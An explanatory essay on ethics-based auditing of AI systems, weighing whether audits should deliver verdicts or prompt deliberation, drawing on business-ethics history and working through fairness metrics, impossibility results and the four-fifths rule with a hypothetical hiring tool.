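# Ethics-based auditing of AI systems: should metrics give a verdict or prompt deliberation?

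## What is an ethics-based audit?

An ethics-based audit is a structured check of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, behaves consistently with stated moral principles. For example, a company might use software to score job applications and reject everyone below a cutoff. Its managers have promised to treat applicants fairly, so they hire an auditor to find out whether the scoring is fair.

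The auditor could report the software's shortlisting rates, say 30 per cent of the men who apply and 24 per cent of the women. If that gap is within a limit agreed in advance, the auditor could report a pass. Or the auditor could give the company a list of questions. Who chose the cutoff, and why? What happens to applicants who fall one point short? Does "fair" mean equal shortlisting rates or equal treatment of equally qualified people, and who in the company decided that?

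Researchers disagree about whether an audit should deliver a verdict or prompt deliberation. In *The algorithm audit* (2021), Brown, Davidovic and Hasan proposed scoring a system on a list of metrics so that regulators and others could act on the result, though they thought a written narrative was more informative than a grade alone. After following an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, Mökander and Floridi concluded in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022) that metrics serve mainly to prompt ethical deliberation, inform design and make a system's values visible, rather than to decide whether the system is "ethical".

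### Definition and baseline

Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, define an ethics-based audit as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. Because the audit assesses behaviour, a company has to demonstrate that it keeps to its code of conduct, not just publish one. The result can be no better than the principles used to judge that behaviour. The researchers accept this, writing that an audit is not morally good in itself and helps only in combination with justifiable values and sincere intentions.

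They chose "ethics-based" over "ethical" because "ethical audit" could be misread as an audit conducted ethically, or as the ethical use of automated systems in auditing. "Ethics-based" also implies less than "ethical", since nobody should read "ethics-based audit" as a finding that the system is ethical.

Brown and colleagues instead define an audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on the rights and interests of the people it affects, which also identifies the features or situations that cause the harm. In their literature review *Ethics-based AI auditing*, Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024) call this definition consequentialist (it looks to consequences) and that of Mökander and colleagues deontological (it looks to duties and rules). Audits based on the two definitions can reach different conclusions. Suppose the hiring company's principles mention privacy and security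 but not older workers, and the software marks older workers down. An auditor who starts from the applicants' interests would report this, but one who checks only for consistency with the company's principles would not.

Much therefore depends on the baseline, meaning the principles, norms or criteria against which the auditor judges. The hiring company might adopt the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, issued in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission set up, or the recommendation on AI adopted the same year by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It might also use its own principles, as AstraZeneca did. Published guidelines broadly converge on five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability, which covers both how a system works and who answers for it. None of these is specific enough for an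 auditor to apply directly to a pile of rejected CVs. Somebody first has to define "justice" in terms that can be checked, and some definitions of fairness are incompatible with one another.

Mökander and colleagues hold that a company's choice of definition matters less than whether it announces the choice and justifies it in public. This rule is lenient, because a company can choose a baseline that it already meets. They also warn of "ethics shopping", the practice of mixing principles from different sources to justify what an organisation already does.

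An ethics-based audit also differs from a legal one in its baseline. Mökander and colleagues describe theirs as a "post-compliance" mechanism, in which the auditor asks what the organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of why anyone would want this kind of audit. In 2012 some YouTube uploaders found that they could earn more advertising money by using thumbnails of their own cleavage and marking their videos as "responses" to popular topical clips. A recommendation algorithm that followed those tags would suggest these videos to people interested in politics. Sandvig and colleagues were extrapolating, since nobody had studied the actual effect, but their point does not depend on it, because such a pattern can deserve scrutiny even though it is legal and no designer intended it. Since an ethics-based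 audit goes beyond the law, the law does not enforce its findings, and a company that dislikes them can ignore them.

### What auditors examine, and who they are

In the hiring company, an auditor could examine a person (the manager who set the cutoff), an organisational unit (the recruitment department), a process (the steps by which the company tests and approves a new version) or the scoring system itself. Looking beyond the software matters because, as Brown and colleagues point out, technically identical algorithms can deserve very different findings depending on how people use them. One firm may let a recruiter overrule the score, while another rejects applicants automatically. Most available measures are narrower. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a 2025 count in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the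 model alone and only 3 per cent targeted the full system.

The auditor must be outside the regular chain of command of the auditee, the organisation under audit. An analyst who reports to the head of recruitment, for example, could not audit the recruitment software. Mökander and colleagues would accept a government body, a contractor, an industry association or a specially designated function within a large organisation. This separation makes collusion less likely and keeps responsibilities distinct. Management is responsible for whether the system is ethically sound, while the auditor verifies management's claims about it and checks that there is enough documentation to answer later questions from authorities or from the people whose cases the system decided.

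In an internal audit, the organisation's own audit team can use inside information about the system. External auditors, as Laine and colleagues explain, typically rely on public information and the model's outputs, and may never see the training data. But according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside stakeholders and the public do not perceive internal audits as credible and independent, while external audits yield objective reports.

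The second half of that claim is too favourable to external auditors, at least to those whom the auditee selects and pays. The doctoral thesis *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) reports the sociologist Mona Sloane's objection that audits commissioned by technology providers are not independent enough. Many audits also fall between internal and external. At AstraZeneca, for example, an outside firm did the audit, the company's internal audit function coordinated it, and the intended readers were the company's own decision-makers.

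### Types of audit

In a process audit, the auditor studies how an organisation builds and oversees its systems, mostly through interviews and documents. At the hiring company, the auditor could ask who approved the cutoff and request the minutes of the meeting. In a technical audit, the auditor tests code, data or outputs, for instance by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name.

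Process audits require less access to proprietary data, and they can improve systems that do not exist yet. But Mökander and Floridi concede that an audit without any technical element cannot verify claims about the effects that a self-learning system has over time. Minutes showing that managers discussed bias do not prove that the software is free of it. The paired CVs, by contrast, may expose a gap between men and women without revealing whether it came from lopsided training data, careless testing or a deliberate decision. An auditor who wants to establish both that a gap exists and what caused it needs both methods.

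Mökander and colleagues also divide audits by what the auditor is trying to learn:

- A functionality audit concerns the rationale behind decisions. Why does the software mark down applicants with gaps in their employment, and what has that to do with the job?
- A code audit is a review of the source code, for instance to see whether an applicant's postcode enters the score.
- An impact audit concerns the type, severity and prevalence of a system's effects. The auditor might count which groups of applicants the software turned away over a year.

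They want auditors to combine all three. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading the code would settle much. No programmer writes a line that tells the computer to discriminate by race, and a harmful pattern may appear only when the code runs on a particular set of data. They pointed to the discussion site Reddit, which had published part of its ranking algorithm. Expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did. Systems that learn from data are even harder to judge by their code, because their decisions depend in large part on learned numerical weights rather than on instructions that a person wrote.

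### Certificates, impact assessments and benchmarks

People in this field use the word "audit" loosely. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call the "AI audit" ecosystem "muddled and imprecise". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a similar problem in laws and policies, where "audit" may refer to a company's assessment of itself or to a rigorous review by independent entities with access to the data. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone how much checking took place.

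An audit is an examination. Its findings can be grounds for a certificate, which is an official document in which a third party attests that a product or organisation has reached some status. An audit can also end without a certificate, since an organisation may audit itself or commission an audit purely for internal purposes, such as learning where it stands.

An impact assessment is a study of a system's consequences. *Examining the Black Box*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research institute) and the charity DataKind UK, distinguishes two kinds. The first is done before launch, usually by whoever builds or commissions the system. In Canada, for example, officials responsible for automated decision systems must complete an online questionnaire that establishes the level of risk, which determines further requirements. The second is done once a system is in use. Researchers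 at Stanford did this in 2018 for the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, comparing outcomes for children before and after the office introduced a predictive risk score.

Unlike an ethics-based audit, neither kind has to start from a stated set of principles. In practice, though, they overlap. Mökander and colleagues surveyed the existing frameworks for ethics-based audits and found them converging on a procedure built around impact assessment, in which the assessor describes the system's purpose, defines criteria, estimates the effects on people, weighs benefits against risks, documents the result and revisits it periodically.

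A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that yields a score, so that developers can compare models. Davis and colleagues show what an audit adds with an example from aerospace, where an audit of how a system's parts work together requires an independent external auditor, a traceable procedure that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the fault. If the fault could lie in the whole system, the auditor has to test the whole system. A high benchmark score for the language model inside the hiring software does not meet these conditions. The model may read CVs accurately while recruiters misuse the software's scores. Under these strict conditions, an internal ethics-based audit would not count as an audit either, because the auditor must be external. Davis and colleagues also found large gaps between traditional expectations of audits and the 58 documents on AI audits that they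 reviewed.

### From software checks to ethics guidelines

The ethics-based audit draws on two practices from the 1970s. Computer scientists began to research how to ensure that software meets predefined standards of functionality and reliability, while economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing. In an audit study, researchers take part under false pretences in a process they suspect of discrimination. In a well-known example from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs and found that white-sounding names brought 50 per cent more call-backs than black-sounding ones. The test depended on the employers not knowing about it.

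Sandvig and colleagues applied the audit study to algorithms in 2014. They began with SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines had tuned to favour its own flights. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told the US Congress that it had built the system to gain this preferential display. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board responded with a rule that let anyone request the ranking criteria. Internet platforms had no such obligation, so Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways for researchers to investigate them, though they expected the platforms to fight back. The methods ranged from reading disclosed code to paying ordinary users to run searches and pass on the results.

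The ethical baselines came later, in published guidelines. Google published its principles in 2018. Microsoft published its own in 2019, as did the European Union and the OECD, and AstraZeneca followed in November 2020. According to Mökander and colleagues, more than 75 organisations had produced such guidelines, nearly all of them abstract, and adopting them was voluntary. Software developers told interviewers that ethics was important in principle but remote from the problems they dealt with at work.

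Audits were supposed to close that gap. In April 2020, researchers from Google, Intel, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and elsewhere suggested that third-party auditors could check AI developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. The professional services firms PwC and Deloitte were also developing frameworks for their clients. Mökander and Floridi (2021) welcomed these efforts in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*. They wrote that ethics offers a way to work through questions but doesn't supply the answers, and that the auditor's job is to ensure that people have asked the right questions. Researchers who ran discrimination audits, by contrast, had often wanted evidence for a lawsuit. Sandvig and colleagues recount that these researchers reported simple percentages so that lawyers and judges could understand them.

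## What are these audits for?

A judge weighing a discrimination claim wants a number from an audit, but a good question may be more useful to a manager planning the next version of a hiring tool. Brown and colleagues therefore have the auditor first establish how people will use the audit, and they distinguish three broad uses. Regulators may need to know whether an algorithm meets a legal standard, such as the US Federal Housing Administration's standards for lending. Companies that sell or buy an algorithm may want to reduce their ethical and reputational risks. Voters, investors, customers and other outsiders may want a general assessment before they decide whom to support or deal with.

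Each finding in this scheme combines a rating of the system on some metric with a rating of how much that metric matters to somebody's interests. Suppose an auditor gives the hiring software a low rating for transparency about data, because applicants cannot find out how long the company keeps their CVs, and rates that transparency as highly relevant to their privacy. A regulator responsible for privacy could act on those two ratings alone, but one responsible only for employment discrimination would have to disregard them. The company's risk manager would need a detailed explanation of the weakness, which might also suggest a remedy. An applicant who cares about privacy could apply elsewhere.

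An auditor can collect the same evidence for different readers and vary only the report. Brown and colleagues think that in industries where algorithms do one narrow job, such as credit scoring or tenant screening, people might prefer numerical scores, which let them compare products.

### What a company can gain from an audit

Most of the purposes Mökander and colleagues list concern the organisation that builds or uses the system. The most basic is diagnosis, since managers need to know what the hiring software does before they can usefully argue about whether it behaves well. An audit can also reveal likely harms before they occur and help to allocate responsibility. If the records show that the head of recruitment set the cutoff against a developer's advice, a court knows whom to hold to account. Audits can also help to reconcile conflicting interests. When applicants want explanations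 but the vendor wants to protect its trade secrets, an authorised auditor can inspect the sensitive parts in confidence.

Mökander and colleagues also hope that audits will increase public trust. Their argument is partly economic, because people who fear automated systems may refuse even those that would do more good than harm. This purpose is riskier than diagnosis, since a reassuring report can raise trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. They write that to earn trust, a company has to give people explanations they can act on, for instance to contest a rejection. They describe all these benefits as far from guaranteed.

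Deliberation matters when decisions are automated because people have to discuss the moral questions in advance, when they design the system or decide how to use it. A recruiter who reads CVs one at a time can decide that a two-year gap doesn't count against an applicant who was caring for a parent. When software scores the CVs, its design fixes how much a gap counts, and nobody reconsiders this for each applicant. In a follow-up article, Mökander and colleagues place their audits under risk management, the use that Brown and colleagues assign to vendors and buyers. Much of the disagreement over verdicts comes from this choice of reader, because auditors can leave the conclusion open when they write for the people building a system but not when they write for a regulator.

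### Compliance assurance and risk assurance

Mökander and colleagues borrow a distinction from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body. In compliance assurance, the auditor compares a system with existing standards. In risk assurance, the auditor asks open-ended questions about how the system works.

An ethics-based audit can take the form of compliance assurance or risk assurance. At the hiring company, an auditor doing compliance assurance could check whether the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates stays within an agreed limit, and give a pass or a fail. An auditor doing risk assurance might ask what would happen to the scores if most applicants began writing their CVs with a chatbot. Nobody has set a threshold for that, so the auditor can only give an explanation, perhaps with a recommendation.

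Mökander and colleagues point out that tools built around minimum requirements give organisations little incentive to exceed the minimum. Open-ended questions avoid this problem, but two auditors may ask different ones, so outsiders can't easily tell from their reports which company did better.

The table matches audit purposes to outputs. Of these purposes, Brown and colleagues discuss regulation, product comparison, risk management and general assessment. The entries on responsibility and redesign apply the same reasoning to the aims of Mökander and colleagues.

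| Purpose | Who uses the result | Suitable output |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce a standard | Regulators | Pass or fail on each interest that the regulator protects |
| Compare products | Buyers of, say, tenant-screening software | Graded scores on a common scale |
| Manage risk | The system's vendor or buyer | A narrative that explains each weakness and possible remedies |
| Decide whom to deal with | Applicants, investors, campaigners | Ratings on the interests they care about, with reasons |
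| Establish responsibility | Managers, courts | A record of who decided what, and when |
| Redesign the system | Developers and managers | Measurements, with questions about what to change |

An audit is nearly useless to its reader when the form of its result doesn't fit what the reader has to do with it. Developers don't know what to change if the only result they get is "fail", and a list of questions alone gives a regulator no grounds for a penalty.

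### Seven criteria for a good audit

Best practice for these audits did not yet exist in 2021, so Mökander and colleagues drew on earlier tools and frameworks to propose seven criteria. An audit should be:

- Holistic: the auditor examines the software together with the people and organisation around it.
- Traceable: the documents show who made each decision, so that others can follow it up.
- Accountable: unethical behaviour leads to proportionate sanctions.
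- Strategic: the company's policies and incentives agree with its stated values.
- Dialectic: the auditor and the auditee work through the questions together.
- Continuous: somebody keeps monitoring the system's effects over time.
- Driving re-design: the findings shape the next version.

They call the criteria aspirational and doubt that any audit will meet all seven at once.

By "dialectic" they mean that auditors and system owners develop methods to suit each case, and that the auditor makes sure people answer the questions adequately. They compare the result to a playbook rather than an answer sheet. Part of their reason is that nobody can easily guarantee a system is free of bias, so the auditor does better to report when it causes harm or departs from what people expect. However, someone still has to decide whether an answer is adequate. If the head of recruitment explains the cutoff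 by saying it has always been 60 points, an auditor who sends the question back has reached a small verdict, even without writing "fail" in the report.

The criterion about redesign is needed because the effects of these systems depend on the setting in which people use them, so designers can't foresee everything before launch. Mökander and colleagues want the audit to run alongside development and feed its findings into each new version. The hiring company might learn that most disputed rejections fall within three points of the cutoff and decide that a recruiter should read those CVs. If the audit only produced a certificate at the end of development, the design would already be finished and no applicant would yet have disputed a rejection.

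### Verifying claims and informing deliberation

Mökander and colleagues write that the auditor should verify claims, secure documentation and, "more proactively", help to spark and inform ethical deliberation. In their follow-up article, they describe the auditor's main responsibility as sparking deliberation and ensuring sufficient documentation. They no longer include verification in that main responsibility, though they still expect audits to help organisations verify claims.

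Verifying and advising can conflict. To inform people's deliberation, an auditor has to sit in their meetings and discuss options with them, which makes it harder to keep the distance needed to verify their claims. For example, an auditor who helps the recruitment department choose a new cutoff this year will be checking the results of that advice next year.

An audit's purpose also affects how candid the company is. Developers may talk freely about a flaw when the aim is to fix it, but they have a reason to keep quiet if admitting it could make them fail. Mökander and colleagues recall that Volkswagen installed software that manipulated its cars' emissions during official tests. To discourage auditors from being too easy on clients, they propose that both the auditor and the system's owner should lose their licences if the system fails. This would be a strong incentive, but it would also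 make the collaboration that Mökander and colleagues want harder, because every frank conversation could become evidence.

A dated log of decisions lets outsiders check what a company did and gives its own staff something definite to discuss. Mökander and colleagues ask that the auditing procedure be regular and open, but they don't require the company to publish everything in the log, since full disclosure might violate privacy or reveal trade secrets.

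### The same dispute in business ethics

People argued about whether audits should give a verdict or prompt dialogue long before anyone audited an algorithm. Social Audit Network's *A brief history of social accounting and audit* traces the term "social audit" to George Goyder in the 1950s. Goyder thought society needed ways to control globalising corporations, as local communities had once controlled local firms. On this view, the audit was mainly for people outside the company.

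A different approach took shape in Denmark in the late 1980s. Pruzan and Thyssen (1990) complained that writers on management treated ethics either as personal intuition or as a set of rules from the top. They argued that both views discouraged conversation between those who make decisions and those affected by them. They defined an ethical decision as one that the affected stakeholders rationally approve. An auditor can't check such a decision against a fixed list, because whether it is ethical depends on what stakeholders conclude after discussion.

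The practical tool was the "Ethical Accounting Statement", developed with a Danish bank, Sbn Bank. It measured how well an organisation lived up to the stakeholder values it had committed to promote. Peter Pruzan explained in a 1998 conference paper, republished by the website HereNow4U as *The Question Of Organisational Consciousness* (2012), that such a statement is not objective, because stakeholders help to develop and interpret it. He thought this made it useful for learning. By 1998, roughly a hundred Danish organisations were using the method more or less regularly, most of them public bodies such as hospitals and schools. Industrial firms had been reluctant to use it.

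Pruzan also described a seminar for 49 leaders of a multinational manufacturer. In small groups, they first chose the values that mattered most in their private lives, and later the values that seemed to underlie the company's actual decisions about matters such as hiring and investment. The two sets of values had nothing in common. The chief executive said he would consider resigning, but he stayed, and the group spent the rest of the programme discussing whether the company should have a code of values and who should write it. The seminar was an exercise, not an audit, and Pruzan does not report whether the company changed, but it shows how a group can expose the values behind its decisions without measuring anything.

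García-Marzá's *Trust and Dialogue* (2005) also treats ethics audits as "a catalyst for company dialogue". Some companies found them useful in this way. Jeremy Piercy, founder of the British retailer Shared Earth, told The Independent that the company's first social audit had shown its environment policies to be "a bit vague". A verdict on compliance would have been premature, because the company had not yet said clearly what it intended to comply with.

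The fair-trade organisation Traidcraft tried both approaches, and *Struggling with the Praxis of Social Accounting* (Gray, Dey and colleagues, 1997) records the results. Traidcraft plc, a British company with about 150 employees, published its first social audit in 1993 with help from the New Economics Foundation, a think tank. The method relied on dialogue, with organisers holding focus groups with each set of stakeholders to identify the main issues, then consulting more widely. In its pure form, this method leaves no room for an objective outside auditor, because it assumes that the organisation does not exist independently of how its stakeholders see it.

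In 1995, Traidcraft's small sister charity, Traidcraft Exchange, went further and asked its financial auditors to publish an opinion on its social accounts as well. The auditors took some persuading and wanted documents, so staff had to write down their principles, keep an audit trail where they could, and note each value judgement and each piece of missing information. Gray and colleagues found that this had a remarkable "tightening-up" effect on the whole process. The accounts still included stakeholders' views, along with descriptions of each relationship and information that stakeholders had a legal or moral right to receive. The prospect of a formal opinion improved the material available for discussion at Traidcraft Exchange, although an organisation this small and open about its values is a favourable case.

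Gray and colleagues nevertheless doubted that any auditor could or should give a social account an unqualified opinion (one without reservations), because so much of the account rests on judgement. They were also split over the auditor's role. They thought it might be possible to separate a "social account", which would present a picture of the organisation that an independent auditor could check, from a "social audit", which would encourage the organisation and its stakeholders to negotiate change. They had not worked out where one ended and the other began. *Stakeholder dialogue for accountability*, an article on corporate responsibility, gives a further reason to separate the two. It distinguishes dialogue for learning from dialogue for making decisions, and argues that blurring them is especially harmful where accountability is concerned. For example, rejected applicants who attend a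 workshop may teach the hiring company a great deal without having any power over the cutoff.

Meanwhile, the field was moving towards common standards. AccountAbility (1999), a professional institute in London, issued the AA1000 framework to raise the quality of social and ethical accounting, auditing and reporting. Common standards make it easier for an outsider to judge whether a company has done this work properly. Disagreement about motives continued. The Spanish-language article *Códigos éticos y auditorías éticas* ("Ethical codes and ethical audits") contrasts a compliance approach, which uses rewards and punishments to enforce rules, with an integrity approach, which seeks voluntary commitment to values people have agreed on together. It describes the two as incompatible in some respects.

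Schöppl, Taddeo and Floridi (2022), in *Ethics Auditing*, reviewed this literature for lessons about AI. They concluded that ethics audits should be comprehensive, involve stakeholders and encourage people to change their behaviour. Audits should also be pragmatic and rigorous, win wide endorsement, and examine both the technology and the organisation. The hardest of their lessons to follow is that an audit should fit its context and still allow comparison with others. The more closely an auditor tailors the questions to one company's hiring software, the harder it is to compare that software with a competitor's. Schöppl and colleagues accept that audits can bring financial benefits but insist that the main goal must remain better ethical performance and meaningful accountability.

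### What auditors miss during development

Yung-Hsuan Wu (2024) argues in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* that existing methods fail even as aids to deliberation, because auditors start too late and work from a fixed list of abstract principles. By the time auditors interview staff and read the documents, the developers have already made the important choices, and the official record leaves out the alternatives they rejected.

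To show what gets lost, Wu spent October to December 2023 observing the Belgrade AI laboratory of a Swiss-Maltese non-governmental organisation that supports small and developing states in diplomacy. The developers were building a system to transcribe and summarise international conferences, so they had to decide what a good summary is. Their answer depended on whom they happened to consult. A linguist taught them to break conversations into questions and answers, and a debater taught them to look for key points and supporting facts. An experienced conference reporter cared only about what speakers had not said in previous years, so the laboratory began research on comparing sessions over time. Wu, a paid intern there, wrote instructions for one of the models based on personal experience of a handful of conferences.

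Another episode concerned a chatbot that answered questions about the conferences by retrieving passages from the transcripts. The laboratory's manager worried that it could mistake a politician's personal opinion for a country's official position, because a retrieved passage might not reveal whether the speaker held office at the time. The developers had also added a button that displayed the source passages so that users could check the answers. They discussed both the risk and the button as matters of performance, never as ethics. Wu concludes that every design decision about an AI model is both technical and ethical. One small laboratory is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the episode shows how an auditor who searched the minutes for the word "ethics" could miss a decision that affected whether users were misled.

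Wu proposes an "ethnographic audit trail," in which a social scientist or ethicist works inside the laboratory and keeps a chronological record of decisions and the circumstances behind them. Software already logs changes to code, but it doesn't record who argued for a change or whose opinion had the most influence. The observer would also present findings to the developers from time to time, which could prompt them to discuss the ethics of their work.

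Wu's complaint that audits come too late does not apply to the audits that Mökander and colleagues propose, which run alongside development. In a follow-up article, they call for intervention at every phase of a system's life. The complaint is stronger against the audits companies actually carry out, especially when the auditor depends on interviews and official documents. Even an auditor who interviews developers while they work may still hear a tidied account of how they reached a decision.

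Despite the complaint about fixed principles, an ethics-based audit needs them as a baseline. Without one, an observer can describe what the developers did but can't establish whether the company kept its promises. Wu accepts that the two methods complement each other and suggests that the observer's notes could serve as evidence in a later audit. The notes might also reveal risks that the company's principles don't cover. At the hiring company, for example, an observer might hear a developer say that the software was trained on the CVs of past employees, nearly all of them young, although no principle mentioned age.

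Wu proposed the audit trail without having tested it, and concedes that it would cost more than applying a metric and be harder to use on a large scale. Access is another obstacle. The laboratory admitted Wu partly because Wu could write some code, and the developers shared more with people who could help with difficult tasks. A company that guards its models as trade secrets may be less willing to let an observer in.

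## What can a fairness metric tell an auditor?

An auditor who applies a fairness metric needs far less access to a company than Wu's observer did. The simplest metrics require only a list of applicants with each person's group and result, and two auditors with the same list will get the same figure. Interpreting the figure is harder, because a tool can meet one reasonable definition of fairness while failing another.

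### One tool, four tests

Suppose a company uses a tool to screen 1,000 job applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Group A has 500 qualified applicants, and group B has 200. The tool selects 500 people from group A, of whom 400 are qualified, and 200 from group B, of whom 160 are. Assume for now that the auditor knows who is qualified.

Statisticians call a selected applicant a "positive" and a rejected one a "negative", and add "true" or "false" depending on whether the tool was right.

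| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| False positives (FP): unqualified but selected | 100 | 40 |
| False negatives (FN): qualified but rejected | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives (TN): unqualified and rejected | 400 | 760 |

The common fairness metrics all come from these counts. In the formulas, N is the number of applicants in the group.

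| Metric | In words | In symbols | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the tool selects | (TP + FP) / N | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | Share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |

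The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Here it is 20/50, or 0.4.

Each row of the table becomes a fairness test when the auditor requires its figure to be equal for both groups. The tool passes the tests for equal true positive rates ("equal opportunity") and equal precision ("predictive parity"). It fails the tests for equal selection rates ("statistical parity") and equal false positive rates.

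Each result matters to different people. Qualified applicants from the two groups had the same chance of selection. A hiring manager can trust recommendations equally for both groups. But unqualified applicants from group A were four times as likely to be selected as those from group B. Anyone worried about how few people from group B work at the company will also see a large gap in selection rates.

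The metrics also require different data. The selection rate requires only the decisions and the applicants' groups. Precision requires the company to follow up the people it hired. The true and false positive rates require knowing how many of the rejected applicants were qualified, which a company rarely knows because it never saw them work. This may be one reason the impact ratio is so widely used.

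### Why the tests conflict

The company might ask the vendor to adjust the tool until it passes every test. Simple arithmetic shows why the vendor can't.

Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified: 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects. The number of true positives is then p × (1 − FNR) × N. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for precision. For every qualified person the tool selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people. At a precision of 80 per cent, that is 0.2/0.8, or one unqualified person for every four qualified ones. Multiplying the true positives by this fraction gives the number of false positives. Dividing the result by the number of unqualified applicants, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

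FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, but p/(1 − p) is four times as large in group A, so the false positive rate must be too. With precision and false negative rates equal, the false positive rates could match only if the tool never selected an unqualified person, in which case both would be zero.

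Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally precise for both groups. In the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova found that both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones, so an equally precise score could not have equal error rates for both groups.

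A "positive" in that dispute was a high-risk score, which could lead a court to deny a defendant bail or lengthen a sentence, so the defendants with a grievance were the false positives. In hiring, a positive is a benefit, and the applicants with a grievance are the false negatives, the qualified people whom the tool rejected.

Chouldechova listed three ways to adjust a tool, each of which sacrifices one of the equalities. In the hiring example they look like this:

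- Accept unequal false positive rates. This is the tool as it stands.
- Accept unequal true positive rates. With precision still at 80 per cent, the company could bring group A's false positive rate down to 5 per cent by selecting only 125 people from that group, 100 of them qualified. It would then reject 400 of the 500 qualified applicants in group A.
- Accept unequal precision. The company could select 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people from group B. Both error rates would then match group A's, but precision in group B would fall to 50 per cent.

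Chouldechova thought unequal precision might be best in at least some cases. Allowing it in the hiring example would raise the impact ratio from 0.4 to 0.64, but the selection rates would still be unequal.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for tools that give scores instead of a yes or no. The result concerns three conditions on a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that an applicant is qualified. Calibration means that, in each group, 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class means that qualified people have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class means the same for unqualified people.

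A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If x is the average score of qualified people and y is that of unqualified people, then px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). This gives y = 1 − x in group A and y = (1 − x)/4 in group B. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, which is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning that the tool gives every qualified person a 1 and everyone else a 0.

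Kleinberg and colleagues found that a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. If 350 of the 1,000 people in each group were qualified, for example, a tool could meet all three by giving everyone a score of 0.35, but it would be useless for choosing whom to hire. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the tool with human recruiters would not remove the conflict between the conditions.

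Asking for approximate equality does not help much either. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool which nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions. How much this matters depends on how far apart the base rates are. In the hiring example, p/(1 − p) is four times as large in one group as in the other, but in the COMPAS figures the ratio is only about 1.6. Chouldechova found that allowing even a small difference in precision in the COMPAS case made a wide range of error rates possible. An auditor should therefore compare the base rates before telling a company that its aims are incompatible.

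### The four-fifths rule

Even a perfect tool would have unequal selection rates. It would select exactly 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, and its impact ratio would still be 0.4. Whether that ratio counts as a failure depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose.

The best-known threshold in hiring is the four-fifths rule, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), and three other federal agencies, among them the Justice and Labor Departments, adopted the rule together in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. There is no theorem that justifies choosing 0.8 over 0.75 or 0.9. The EEOC has called the rule a "rule of thumb" and said that it applies to selection with AI, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra.

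To reach 0.8 while selecting 500 people from group A, the company would have to select 400 from group B. Only 200 people in group B are qualified, so precision there could not exceed 50 per cent. The company could instead keep selecting 200 people from group B and cut group A to 250, but then it would reject at least half of group A's qualified applicants. People who think that equally qualified applicants deserve equal chances will object to both changes. Others may accept them, for example because they doubt the company's judgement of who is qualified, or because group B had less access to training.

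The agencies did not intend the rule to be applied mechanically. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. For example, if a company selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The company described earlier, which shortlisted 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, has a ratio of exactly 0.8. The rule does not cover that case, because its wording refers only to rates below or above four-fifths.

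A ratio of selection rates also does not show the absolute difference between them. Rates of 90 and 72 per cent differ by 18 percentage points and give a ratio of 0.8, while rates of 2 and 1 per cent differ by only one point but give a lower ratio of 0.5.

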